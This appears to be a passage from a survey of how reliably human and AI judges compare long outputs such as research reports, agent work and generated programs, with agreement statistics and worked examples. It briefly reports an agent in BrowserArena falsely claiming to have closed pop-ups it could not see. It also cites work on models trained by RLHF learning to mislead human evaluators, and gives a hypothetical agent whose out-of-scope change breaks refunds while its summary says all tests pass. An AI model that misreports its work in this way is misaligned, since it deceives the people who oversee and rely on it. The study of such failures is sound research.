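None of these signs shows whether a fast judge has become skilful or careless. Organisers have to check the choices themselves, for example by giving judges some of the same pairs early and late in the session and seeing whether they choose consistently. This would miss a shortcut the judge used from the start. For research reports, a better test is to include a few pairs in which one report has a serious citation error that the organisers know about. If judges catch these errors in the morning and miss them in the afternoon, they have stopped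 checking, even if their pace hasn't changed.

### Tired before the second report

The direct evidence on fatigue comes from short works. Both the Louvain tutorial and *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* predict that longer texts will tire judges more, but neither tests this by giving the same judges short and long texts. Few studies have varied length systematically, and even the longer essays in the Louvain studies mostly take less than three minutes to read.

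This gap may be partly due to what researchers have chosen to study. Buckley and Kimbell (2026), in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, observe that much of the research covers algorithms and feasibility, with little on how people make the judgements. They have built an open platform that records the judging process, which could help show when judges start to skim.

Long reports also change when judges tire. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study made 202 decisions in about four hours. At 24 minutes of reading per pair, 202 comparisons of 3,000-word reports would take about 80 hours. Judges will therefore make far fewer decisions in a session, and could tire noticeably between starting the first report in a pair and finishing the second.

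A drift in severity then no longer cancels out, because the judge is fresh for the first report and tired for the second. If the judge becomes more lenient, as the four markers of English compositions did, the second report benefits. If the judge starts to skim, they may miss the second report's errors, which helps it, or its best points, which hurts it. Most of the Austrian teachers read the left-hand text first, so either effect could be mistaken for a preference for one side of the screen.

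Developers can measure the overall effect of reading order by giving two groups of judges the same pairs in opposite orders. If the second report wins 55% of the time across both groups, being read second gives a report an advantage of about 0.2 logits. That is small compared with the differences between pupils' essays, but it could easily decide a comparison between two strong models if one model's reports always came second.

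## Agreement between judges of long model reports

In a comparative judgement session, judges usually compare a pupil's essay with ten or more others, but a research report in a preference dataset is often compared with only one. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports by AI research systems, which search the web and write long answers with citations. The pairs contained 128 different reports, of which 96 appeared once and 32 twice. Because only one person judged each pair, nobody can calculate from these choices how often two judges would agree.

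The same 80 choices contain far more information about the systems, because only seven systems wrote the reports and each took part in about 23 comparisons. Larger collections work the same way. Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Each vote normally compares a new pair of answers, but the votes for each model add up.

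### Stable rankings from noisy votes

Suppose judges prefer model A's response to model B's 60% of the time. A single vote then favours the weaker model 40% of the time. A majority of 25 votes on different prompts favours A about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98% of the time. Adding votes doesn't make each one more reliable, but their random errors largely cancel out.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how many votes are needed to identify which of two models voters prefer. They used 4,000 Arena votes covering nine models, with about 120 votes for each of 33 pairs. For the 23 pairs in which one model won at least 60% of the votes, they drew random samples of votes and checked whether each sample favoured the same model as the full set. For 15 pairs, samples of 25 votes did so at least 95% of the time. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and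 one needed 100. These results slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because the samples came from the same votes they were checked against. The test also leaves out the ten closest pairs, which are the hardest to rank.

Han and Kim also had five AI judges compare the same answers. All five had low agreement with the individual human votes, with kappas of 0.05 to 0.30, but two of them ranked the nine models almost as the voters did, reversing only 2 of the 36 pairs. Two others reversed 6 pairs. The fifth reversed 15, close to the 18 expected from a random order. That judge favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, and collecting more of its verdicts would not have changed this.

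How well an AI judge evaluates single responses is therefore only a rough guide to how well it ranks models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that ordering AI judges by one ability can give a substantially different result from ordering them by the other.

Han and Kim had only one human vote on each pair of answers, so when all the AI judges disagreed with the voter, the researchers could not tell whether the voter had chosen carelessly or the AI judges had made the same mistake. Measuring how noisy human choices are requires at least two people to judge the same pair.

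### Five experts and six research systems

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI did this for long reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge reports that six research systems had written on computer science questions. For each question, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes.

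Two experts judged each of 600 pairs of reports and gave the same verdict on 55.0% of them. The pairs came from 200 questions, each with a ranking of three reports, which contains three pairs. The judging must have taken at least 300 hours in total.

Chance agreement would be below 50% because the experts had three possible verdicts, including a tie. If two experts each declared a tie at random for a fifth of the pairs and split the rest evenly between the two responses, they would agree only 36% of the time. The experts agreed more often than that, so they clearly shared some idea of quality, but one expert's verdict did not reliably predict another's.

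The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed that expert's ratings of relevance and coverage. Another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The essay judges with different profiles differed in a similar way.

The paper also reports correlations between the experts' preferences and an automatic score, for which a language model rates each report's coverage, relevance and citations. The system-level correlation of 0.40 compares two rankings of the six systems, and the response-level correlation of 0.25 compares verdicts on individual reports. Neither measures agreement between experts. On the pairs where both experts agreed, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.36.

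Hwang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences work better for evaluating whole systems than single reports. This is plausible, since each system appeared in about 200 pairs and each report in only two. But with only six systems, reversing the order of one pair of systems changes the system-level correlation by 0.13. Leaving out Elicit raised that correlation from 0.40 to 0.70, and the researchers suspect that their own reformatting had made Elicit's reports less appealing. The correlations also can't show whether five other experts would have ranked the systems in the same order. Testing that would require comparing rankings from separate groups of experts, as in split-half reliability.

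The effect of expertise is less certain than the paper suggests. In one additional round, four of the experts picked questions close to their own field, and the automatic score matched 65.0% of their preferences. In another, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, and the score matched 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues infer that an AI judge resembles someone with general knowledge of a field more than a specialist. But the rounds contained only 60 and 75 pairs, so the gap of about eight percentage points could easily be chance. The rounds also used different questions and slightly different systems. Only one expert judged each question, so the results can't show whether specialists agree with one another more than other experts do.

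### Most disagreements involve a tie

In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if these pairs receive half credit. The 82.9% can't be right if both figures cover the same pairs. The experts disagreed on 45% of the pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 percentage points, for a total of 77.5%.

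The 82.9% makes sense if those cases received full credit. The experts' verdicts would then break down as follows:

| Verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 55% |
| A tie from one expert and a winner from the other | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 17% |

Giving ties true half credit would produce a rate of about 69%. The same judgements can therefore yield an agreement rate of 55%, 69% or 83%, depending on how researchers count ties.

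Forcing experts to choose would also produce roughly the same agreement as half credit. An expert who saw a tie and had to toss a coin, as some of Bramley's examiners did, would match the other expert's choice half the time. Agreement could even fall slightly below 69%, because two experts who both saw a tie would agree only half the time.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, shows the same pattern. Human annotators gave exactly the same verdict on 44.0% of comparisons and contradicted each other outright on 10%. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for exact agreement is wide, from 30% to 58%.

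Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, analysed five people's verdicts on 120 pairs of model answers. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had removed a sixth person for agreeing less with the rest, so these figures somewhat overstate how well a new group would agree.

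Ties also cause trouble for AI judges. The automated evaluator in *CompareDR* agreed with the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs. It missed all seven ties the reviewer had declared, but picked the same winner on 95% of the other 73 pairs.

When one judge calls a tie and another slightly prefers one report, the disagreement does little harm in training data because either label is nearly right. Disagreement is more serious when judges pick opposite winners, since the label then depends on who judged the pair. But a judge may also call a tie because they missed the only error that separates the two reports.

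### Three experts on each of 5,651 pairs

The largest of these studies of long reports did not allow ties. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 pairs of reports in Chinese and English. Both reports in a pair answered the same question, and three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. The experts had to read both reports in full, compare them side by side and pick a winner. The guidelines suggested an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

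Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Judges who picked at random would agree half the time, so part of this figure is luck. Kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

Here $A$ is the agreement rate and $A_c$ is the rate expected by chance. With $A_c = 0.5$, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.428, so the experts' agreement was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is Fleiss' kappa, which suits panels whose members change from item to item, whereas Cohen's kappa compares two particular judges.

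The number of options also affects kappa. In the Setswana tweet study, a slightly lower agreement rate gave a much higher kappa, because students choosing among five labels would agree less often by chance.

Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs of reports, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. This unanimity rate adds almost no information to the 71.4% agreement rate. When three judges choose between two reports, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs of judges agrees. An agreement rate of 71.4% therefore implies that the judges were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs of reports.

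Agreement varied modestly by topic. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). These values correspond to agreement rates of about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67%. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to some topics being easier to verify. That may be true, but the experts had little time to verify anything. At 250 words a minute, 15 minutes is enough to read 3,750 words once, without rereading or opening a source. Experts may agree more about legal reports because a legal question makes it clearer what a good answer should cover.

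The way Lv and colleagues chose the reports probably lowered agreement. They discarded candidates with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each question, so the experts rarely saw a pair that was easy to judge.

Several other steps probably raised agreement. Before starting, each expert had to match at least 80% of the researchers' verdicts on 20 practice pairs. The guidelines also ranked the qualities to consider when a choice was close, starting with how well the report answered the question. The researchers sent some low-confidence pairs back for new judgements. A panel without this training and checking might well agree on fewer than 71% of the same pairs.

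### Comparing agreement across benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues list the agreement between human judges reported for other benchmarks of research systems. The table shows their own result beside those for four of these benchmarks: OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Published agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 6 | 55.0% |
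| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | Cohen's kappa of 0.87 |

The treatment of ties alone could move Hwang and colleagues' figure from 55% to 83%, almost the whole range of percentages in the table, so the table doesn't show that ResearchQA had better judges than they did. The last row gives a kappa of 0.87 rather than a percentage. If judges had to pick a winner and each side won half the time, that would mean agreement on about 94% of pairs.

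Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. As expected, experts agreed more often when the systems differed more in quality. When Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for selected pairs of systems, the experts agreed on 55.3% of the report pairs from the two best systems, which were close in quality, and on 73.1% of those from the best and worst systems.

Each of these two figures probably rests on only about 40 pairs of reports, so some of the gap could be due to chance. The researchers also identified the best and worst systems from the experts' own verdicts, which favours a large gap. Still, a benchmark that includes one very weak system will generally show higher agreement than one that compares only the strongest systems. The number of systems seems less important. DeepResearchGym compared seven, more than any other benchmark in the table, and apparently had the highest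 agreement.

The most useful agreement rate for a developer is therefore one measured with the developer's own systems, prompts and judges. If judges may declare ties, it helps to report separately how often they picked opposite winners and how often only one of them declared a tie.

### The same judge three days later

Two judges can disagree because they want different things from a report, or because each is inconsistent. Asking the same person to make the same comparison twice helps separate these causes.

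*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeated their own choices between chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

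Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. Those who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Not all the changes were reversals, because participants could also rate the answers about the same the second time.

The sample is small: even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and with only ten people the real uncertainty is larger. The task was also very different from judging a research report, which takes much longer to read. The extra reading could make judges less consistent, but it may also give them firmer grounds for a choice.

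If people judge the same pair of responses twice, and their second judgement is independent of their first, they will on average agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, so on that assumption they would have repeated their own choices at least that often. They may have been more consistent than the chatbot users because they had training and could not declare ties.

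Hwang and colleagues found another sign that first judgements are not always firm. They showed experts passages whose relevance the expert and the AI judge had rated differently, along with the AI judge's reasoning where available. The experts stood by their own rating only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the AI judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Some experts may have found the AI judge's reasoning persuasive, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than changed ratings would be if experts repeated the judgement without prompting.

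### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to work out from an agreement rate how often the judges are right. Suppose each pair has a better report, and each judge independently picks it with probability $q$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With Lv and colleagues' agreement rate of 0.714, $q$ is about 0.83. All three judges are then right 57% of the time and exactly two are right 35% of the time, so the majority is right about 92% of the time. If this were correct, moderate agreement would be enough to produce quite accurate labels.

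The calculation depends on two assumptions that usually fail. One is that every pair is equally difficult. The differences between topics and between close and distant systems suggest that difficulty varies. As an extreme case, suppose 43% of the pairs are so obvious that every judge gets them right, and the other 57% are so close that judges choose at random. The agreement rate is again about 71%, but a single judge is now right only 71% of the time. A majority of three judges does no better, because it is still right only half the time on the close pairs.

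The other assumption is that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on 10% of pairs all the judges choose the same confident but wrong report, while on the rest they choose independently and with equal accuracy. An agreement rate of 71.4% then implies that a single judge is right 72% of the time and a majority of three 81% of the time.

| What lies behind 71.4% agreement | One judge is right | A majority of three is right |
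|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, equally difficult pairs | 83% | 92% |
| 43% obvious pairs, 57% coin tosses | 71% | 71% |
| All judges wrong together on 10% of pairs | 72% | 81% |

The equation for $q$ also has a second solution, 0.17, because judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as judges who are usually right. In the heat pump example, nine of ten judges chose the report that misused a study, and the agreement rate was 80%. The formula gives a $q$ of either 0.89 or 0.11, and the lower value is correct.

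Lv and colleagues treat their agreement rate of 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, but the true limit probably lies between 71.4% and about 92%. The labels are majority verdicts, which are less noisy than individual choices. A perfect model could match about 92% of them if all pairs were equally difficult, and would be limited to 71.4% only in the extreme case where every pair was either obvious or a coin toss. Their own model reached 65.7%. They conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, but it may have had more room to improve than they suggest.

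Three judges per pair can't show which case is closest to the truth, because all three cases in the table produce the same share of unanimous panels. Five judges would help, because about 20% of panels should split three to two if all pairs are equally difficult, but about 36% should if the pairs are a mixture of obvious choices and coin tosses. A developer could recruit five judges for a few hundred pairs and count the three-to-two splits.

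Counting three-to-two splits would not reveal the mistakes that judges share. If all judges were wrong together on 10% of the pairs, about 23% of five-person panels would split three to two, which is hard to distinguish from the 20% expected if they shared no mistakes.

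## Comparing the work of AI agents

Judges comparing two research reports have the full text of both, even if they don't have time to check it. An AI agent that works for hours on a codebase or a spreadsheet leaves much more behind: the files it changed, the commands it ran, and any effects they had elsewhere. Someone therefore has to decide what the judges will see before they can compare two agents.

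### Four views of the same work

An online shop asks two agents to let customers use discount codes at checkout. Each agent changes about 200 lines of code and adds tests, and every test passes. But agent A, unlike agent B, also tidies up a rounding function that the refund code relies on. With agent A's change, the shop refunds the wrong amount when a customer returns an order paid for partly with a gift card, and no test covers that case.

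Judges who see only the final product (the changed lines and the test results) find both pieces of work equally neat. They can see that A changed the rounding function, but the refund code is not among the changed lines, so they see no sign of the problem. A may even look better because it cleaned up some old code.

Judges given a running copy of the shop can buy things with discount codes in both versions. They would find the fault only by returning an order paid for partly with a gift card, which few would think to try. Running a program helps judges find faults such as a button that does nothing, but they will miss faults that appear only in cases they don't try.

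Both agents summarize their work as "Added discount codes; all tests pass." The summaries are accurate and take seconds to read, but a summary leaves out anything the agent failed to notice.

The full record of an agent's steps contains the most information. It might show that agent A searched for other uses of the rounding function, found the refund code and moved on without testing it, but a judge would have to find that moment among hundreds of others. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch, which took about 1,000 model calls on average and 14,407 in the longest run. At ten seconds per call, reading an average run would take nearly three hours, and the longest would take 40. The record also lists what the agent did, not everything that resulted, so if agent A never looked at the refund code, refunds won't appear in its record.

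Ten judges who see only the code changes, the shop or the summaries will probably split evenly or lean towards A.

### Seven-hour tasks in GDPval

In the best-known comparison of long professional work, judges see the final product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation for which professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The deliverables include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. The published results cover 220 of the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average, though the paper's figures differ. Its cost analysis gives 404 minutes, while a table in its appendix gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5.

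Graders from the relevant occupation see the request, any reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and rank a model's work against a human professional's. OpenAI collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three people grade each one. Each model therefore has nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total, which makes nearly 14,000 for the seven models if none are missing.

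A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. At an hour each, 1,980 comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work. The real total may be lower, because graders could rank several deliverables in one sitting.

Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The experts judging computer science reports agreed at a similar rate, about 69%, under the same rule. OpenAI's GPT-5-based automatic grader agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access.

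Agreement between graders depends partly on how often a model wins, which an average over all the models doesn't show. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who each preferred GPT-4o's work at random in one comparison out of eight would agree 78% of the time by chance. For GPT-5, which won 39% of its comparisons, the same calculation gives only 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement should therefore fall as models approach the professionals' level, even if the graders are equally careful.

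A count of wins and losses also doesn't show how bad the losses are, since a slightly dull slide deck and dangerous medical advice each count as one loss. OpenAI asked other experts to look again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they judged it better than the professional's work. In most of the rest, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

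The conference version, *GDPval* (2026), covers the same 44 occupations. A follow-up, GDPval-AA, is now in its second version. According to systems-analysis.ru's reference page *GDPval-AA v2*, it was developed because paid experts are accurate but too slow and expensive for continuous testing. AI graders would solve that problem, but OpenAI's results suggest that they would agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other.

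### Judging whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used even longer work. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. To rank AI agents, judges decided which of two agents' deliverables came closer to completing the project, spending 17.4 minutes on each comparison.

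Two judges gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37%, one judge presumably picked a winner and the other did not. If those cases counted as half agreement, the agreement rate would be about 75%, slightly above GDPval's figure, although these judges spent much less time.

The judges also compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Their agreement was much higher here, at 94.4%, but this is hardly any evidence that judges can recognise the rare success. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time.

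### Comparing programs that run

Comparisons of code increasingly let people use the resulting program. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a website where users ask two anonymous models for a program, run both versions and can edit the code before voting. The site shows both results at the same time so that a faster model gains no advantage. It collected 4,731 usable votes on ten models.

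Two experts also judged 470 of these sessions. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. These rates are higher than those for long reports, but the programs came from short conversations with a chatbot, and a user can often see within seconds that one program doesn't work. Agreement may not be as high for changes to a large codebase.

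*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied websites and games that coding agents built for Arena users. Each of the 6,858 pairs received one vote, from a user who had spent one to ten minutes trying both versions. With only one vote per pair, the study can't measure how often users agree. The researchers also removed ties and any pair in which a program failed to build, so the votes exclude the closest pairs and the most obvious failures.

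They used the votes to test what information helps an AI judge agree with human voters. An AI judge that read only the code matched the voter 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a recording of an AI agent using the website raised it to 69.1%. Neither helped a second judge. Seeing the program run therefore seems to help some judges slightly.

The benefit of playing the game was clearer when the judge had to decide whether something worked. In a separate set of games, Chi and colleagues labelled 412 requirements, such as the player being able to stand on a platform, as working or broken. An AI judge that read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements, and one that could also play the game recognised 71.1%.

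Even with the game running, the AI judge missed nearly three in ten broken requirements. Chi and colleagues took these faults from users' complaints, so the list would not include a fault that no user ran into, like the wrong gift card refund. Since users found the faults by playing, the test may also favour a judge that plays. The votes and the requirements come from different programs, so they can't show how often voters chose the version with fewer faults.

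Bai and colleagues come closer to checking votes against tests. They had four agents build games for 108 tasks. Automated tests checked whether each game followed the rules in its specification, such as how much damage an attack should do. People also played pairs of games made for the same task and voted for the better one, without knowing which agents had built them.

| Agent's model | Score on rule tests (out of 100) | Expected win rate in players' votes |
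|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 36% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on the tests, but players strongly preferred GPT-6 Astra's games. This may be because Kimi K3 mostly checked its work without displaying the game, while GPT-6 Astra mostly built and ran the game. Problems with the camera or controls can spoil a game even if it follows every rule.

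The players may still have been right, since the tests didn't check anything on the screen. Neither the vote nor the tests can therefore replace the other. Four agents are too few to establish how closely the two measures are related in general. Bai and colleagues also don't report how many people voted or how often the voters agreed, although they write that a completed study must disclose the number of valid votes.

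A report's appearance can also conflict with its correctness. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had submitted their own data and compared two agents' complete analyses. Three AI judges assessed 500 of the pairs and agreed in 37 of them that one report had better charts while the other was more correct. Users chose the report judged more correct in 40.5% of those 37 pairs, while the AI judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

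With 37 pairs, the 95% interval for the users runs from about 25% to 56%, so they may have had no preference. The AI judges usually chose the more correct report, but this is expected because they had also decided which report was more correct. A specialist would have to check the analyses to find out how often users picked the worse report.

None of these studies tracked how the winning work performed in later use. For the online shop, that would mean seeing what happened when a customer with a gift card asked for a refund.

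### Comparing the records themselves

People have compared records of agents' steps, but only short ones. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users submitted tasks for web-browsing agents. They saw a written trace of each agent's steps and an animation of its browser, then voted for one agent or a tie. The study collected 109 usable votes.

To measure agreement, the researchers had new participants judge 25 of the tasks again, for a total of 165 judgements. People made the same choice 57.6% of the time, or 83% with ties left out. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people differ more about when to call a tie than about which agent did better. Most disagreements about long reports also involve a tie.

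But the participants took only 57 seconds per task on average. In that time they could watch an animation and skim a few steps, but not check whether each step did what the agent intended. Their agreement was almost the same as that of the judges who spent 17.4 minutes on freelance projects. The tasks were very different, but the similarity suggests that agreement is weak evidence of how thoroughly people examined the work.

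A trace can also mislead a judge, because the agent writes part of it. In BrowserArena, each step includes the agent's own assessment of whether it achieved its previous goal, so a judge who trusts these assessments is relying on the agent's summary of its own work. DeepSeek-R1 came first in the users' votes, although it could not process screenshots. In a follow-up test, it consistently misled users by claiming to have closed pop-up banners that it could not detect.

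Two other projects come close to having judges compare long records of two agents' work. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system in which judges watch replays of both agents' work and see both results. Assigning three judges to each of a random share of the tasks, as the system does, would be a good way to measure agreement, but the paper contains only worked examples and simulations. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts received records of agents' steps and spent 68 minutes on each of 40 cases, but they used the records as background for comparing two plans for evaluating those agents, along with the code.

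No study appears to have measured how reliably people compare the complete records of two agents that each worked for hours. Agreement rates from GDPval and BrowserArena don't measure this, because GDPval's graders saw no record and BrowserArena's runs were short.

### Judging the product or the process

The nearest parallel in education is the e-scape project, whose design portfolios each contained about a day's work, much like a GDPval task. Judges could see how a pupil's idea had developed as well as its final form. The project's high reliability suggests that people can agree about such work, although adaptive pairing probably inflated the figures.

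Unlike a pupil's portfolio, an agent's work can cause harm outside the material being judged. A portfolio shows the pupil's process openly, and a bad sketch in it does no damage to anything else. An agent may delete a file, change a security setting or send an email while it works, and the finished product can look the same whether or not it did. The record of its work may include the command that caused the damage without showing the damage itself.

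Someone who only needs a slide deck can reasonably judge the deck alone. The process matters more to a developer who will train an agent on the comparison results or give that agent access to important systems. If one agent tested its work and another got the same answer by luck, the difference will show up on later tasks, but training on votes for the product alone would reward both equally.

People seem to agree less about the process, though. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two raters labelled 103 tasks and agreed less about how well the agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since a judge can mark an agent down for taking an unfamiliar route that works well.

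People agree much more when they answer narrower questions about a record. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had graduate students read the complete record of an agent's actions, with screenshots, and use written rules to decide whether the agent had completed the task. Two students agreed on 89% to 99% of the runs, depending on the agent. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.88, so they didn't agree just because most runs had the same outcome. The students judged one run at a time, so the result supports checking individual records but doesn't show how reliably people compare them.

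It therefore makes sense to have judges compare the products and, separately, answer a few specific questions about each record, such as whether the agent changed anything outside the task or deleted or weakened a test. In the shop example, a useful question would be whether the agent changed a function that other code relies on and, if so, whether it tested that code. A judge answering it would go straight to agent A's rounding function, without reading every step or guessing that gift card refunds were worth trying.

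## Errors that judges share or cannot see

If ten judges try both versions of the online shop and all miss the gift card fault because nothing they tried revealed it, they share the same error, and combining their judgments won't cancel it out. Adding judges removes only the part of the error that differs from one judge to the next.

Suppose each judge gives a report a score, and each score contains an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ scores has a variance of

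$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As the panel grows, the part divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero and $\rho$ stays the same. With a correlation of 0.3, ten judges reduce the error variance to $0.37\sigma^2$ and a hundred reduce it to $0.307\sigma^2$, but no panel can reduce it below $0.3\sigma^2$. A panel of $n$ correlated judges has the same error variance as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. At this correlation, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only 3.3.

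### Reliable scores that are wrong

SSR and split-half reliability both count an error that judges share as a true difference between items, so they can be high even when the scores measure quality poorly.

The table shows how this happens in a set of closely matched reports. Their true quality has a variance of 0.25, each judge's error has a variance of 1, and the errors correlate at 0.3.

| Judges | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
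|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Going from 20 judges to 100 makes the scores almost perfectly reliable but hardly any more accurate. How much a shared bias reduces accuracy depends on how much the reports differ in true quality. If the variance in true quality were 2.25 instead, 20 judges' scores would correlate with true quality at 0.93. A shared bias that barely affects the ranking of a year group's essays can therefore outweigh the difference in quality between two strong models.

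### How much error judges share

We can measure the correlation between judges' errors only when we know the right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming task where this was possible. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and the researchers knew the answer from a full set of tests. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other.

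If the students' verdicts had only the truth in common, they would have correlated with each other at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was higher, which implies that their errors correlated at about 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the average verdict of ten such students would have a reliability of 0.94 but a correlation of only 0.60 with the truth.

Fact-checkers show a similar shortfall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A single worker was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If workers had erred independently and all sentences had been equally difficult, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences were presumably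 harder than others, which explains part of the gap. But on a sentence that most people get wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts. They tested these judges on response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on 92% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

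Mixing strong and weak models made the errors much more independent and the verdicts slightly more accurate. Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones doubled this to 3.8. The share of pairs that the majority vote judged correctly rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

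Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether the ten judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of draws when they treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Ten human votes on each of 100 pairs likewise should not be counted as 1,000 independent observations.

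Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

Kohli estimates that people share fewer errors than the models do, with ten annotators equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But these datasets defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the errors that a human panel can't correct. The students' correlation of about 0.5 was measured on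 a task with an outside standard of truth, so it is a more relevant warning for research reports and code.

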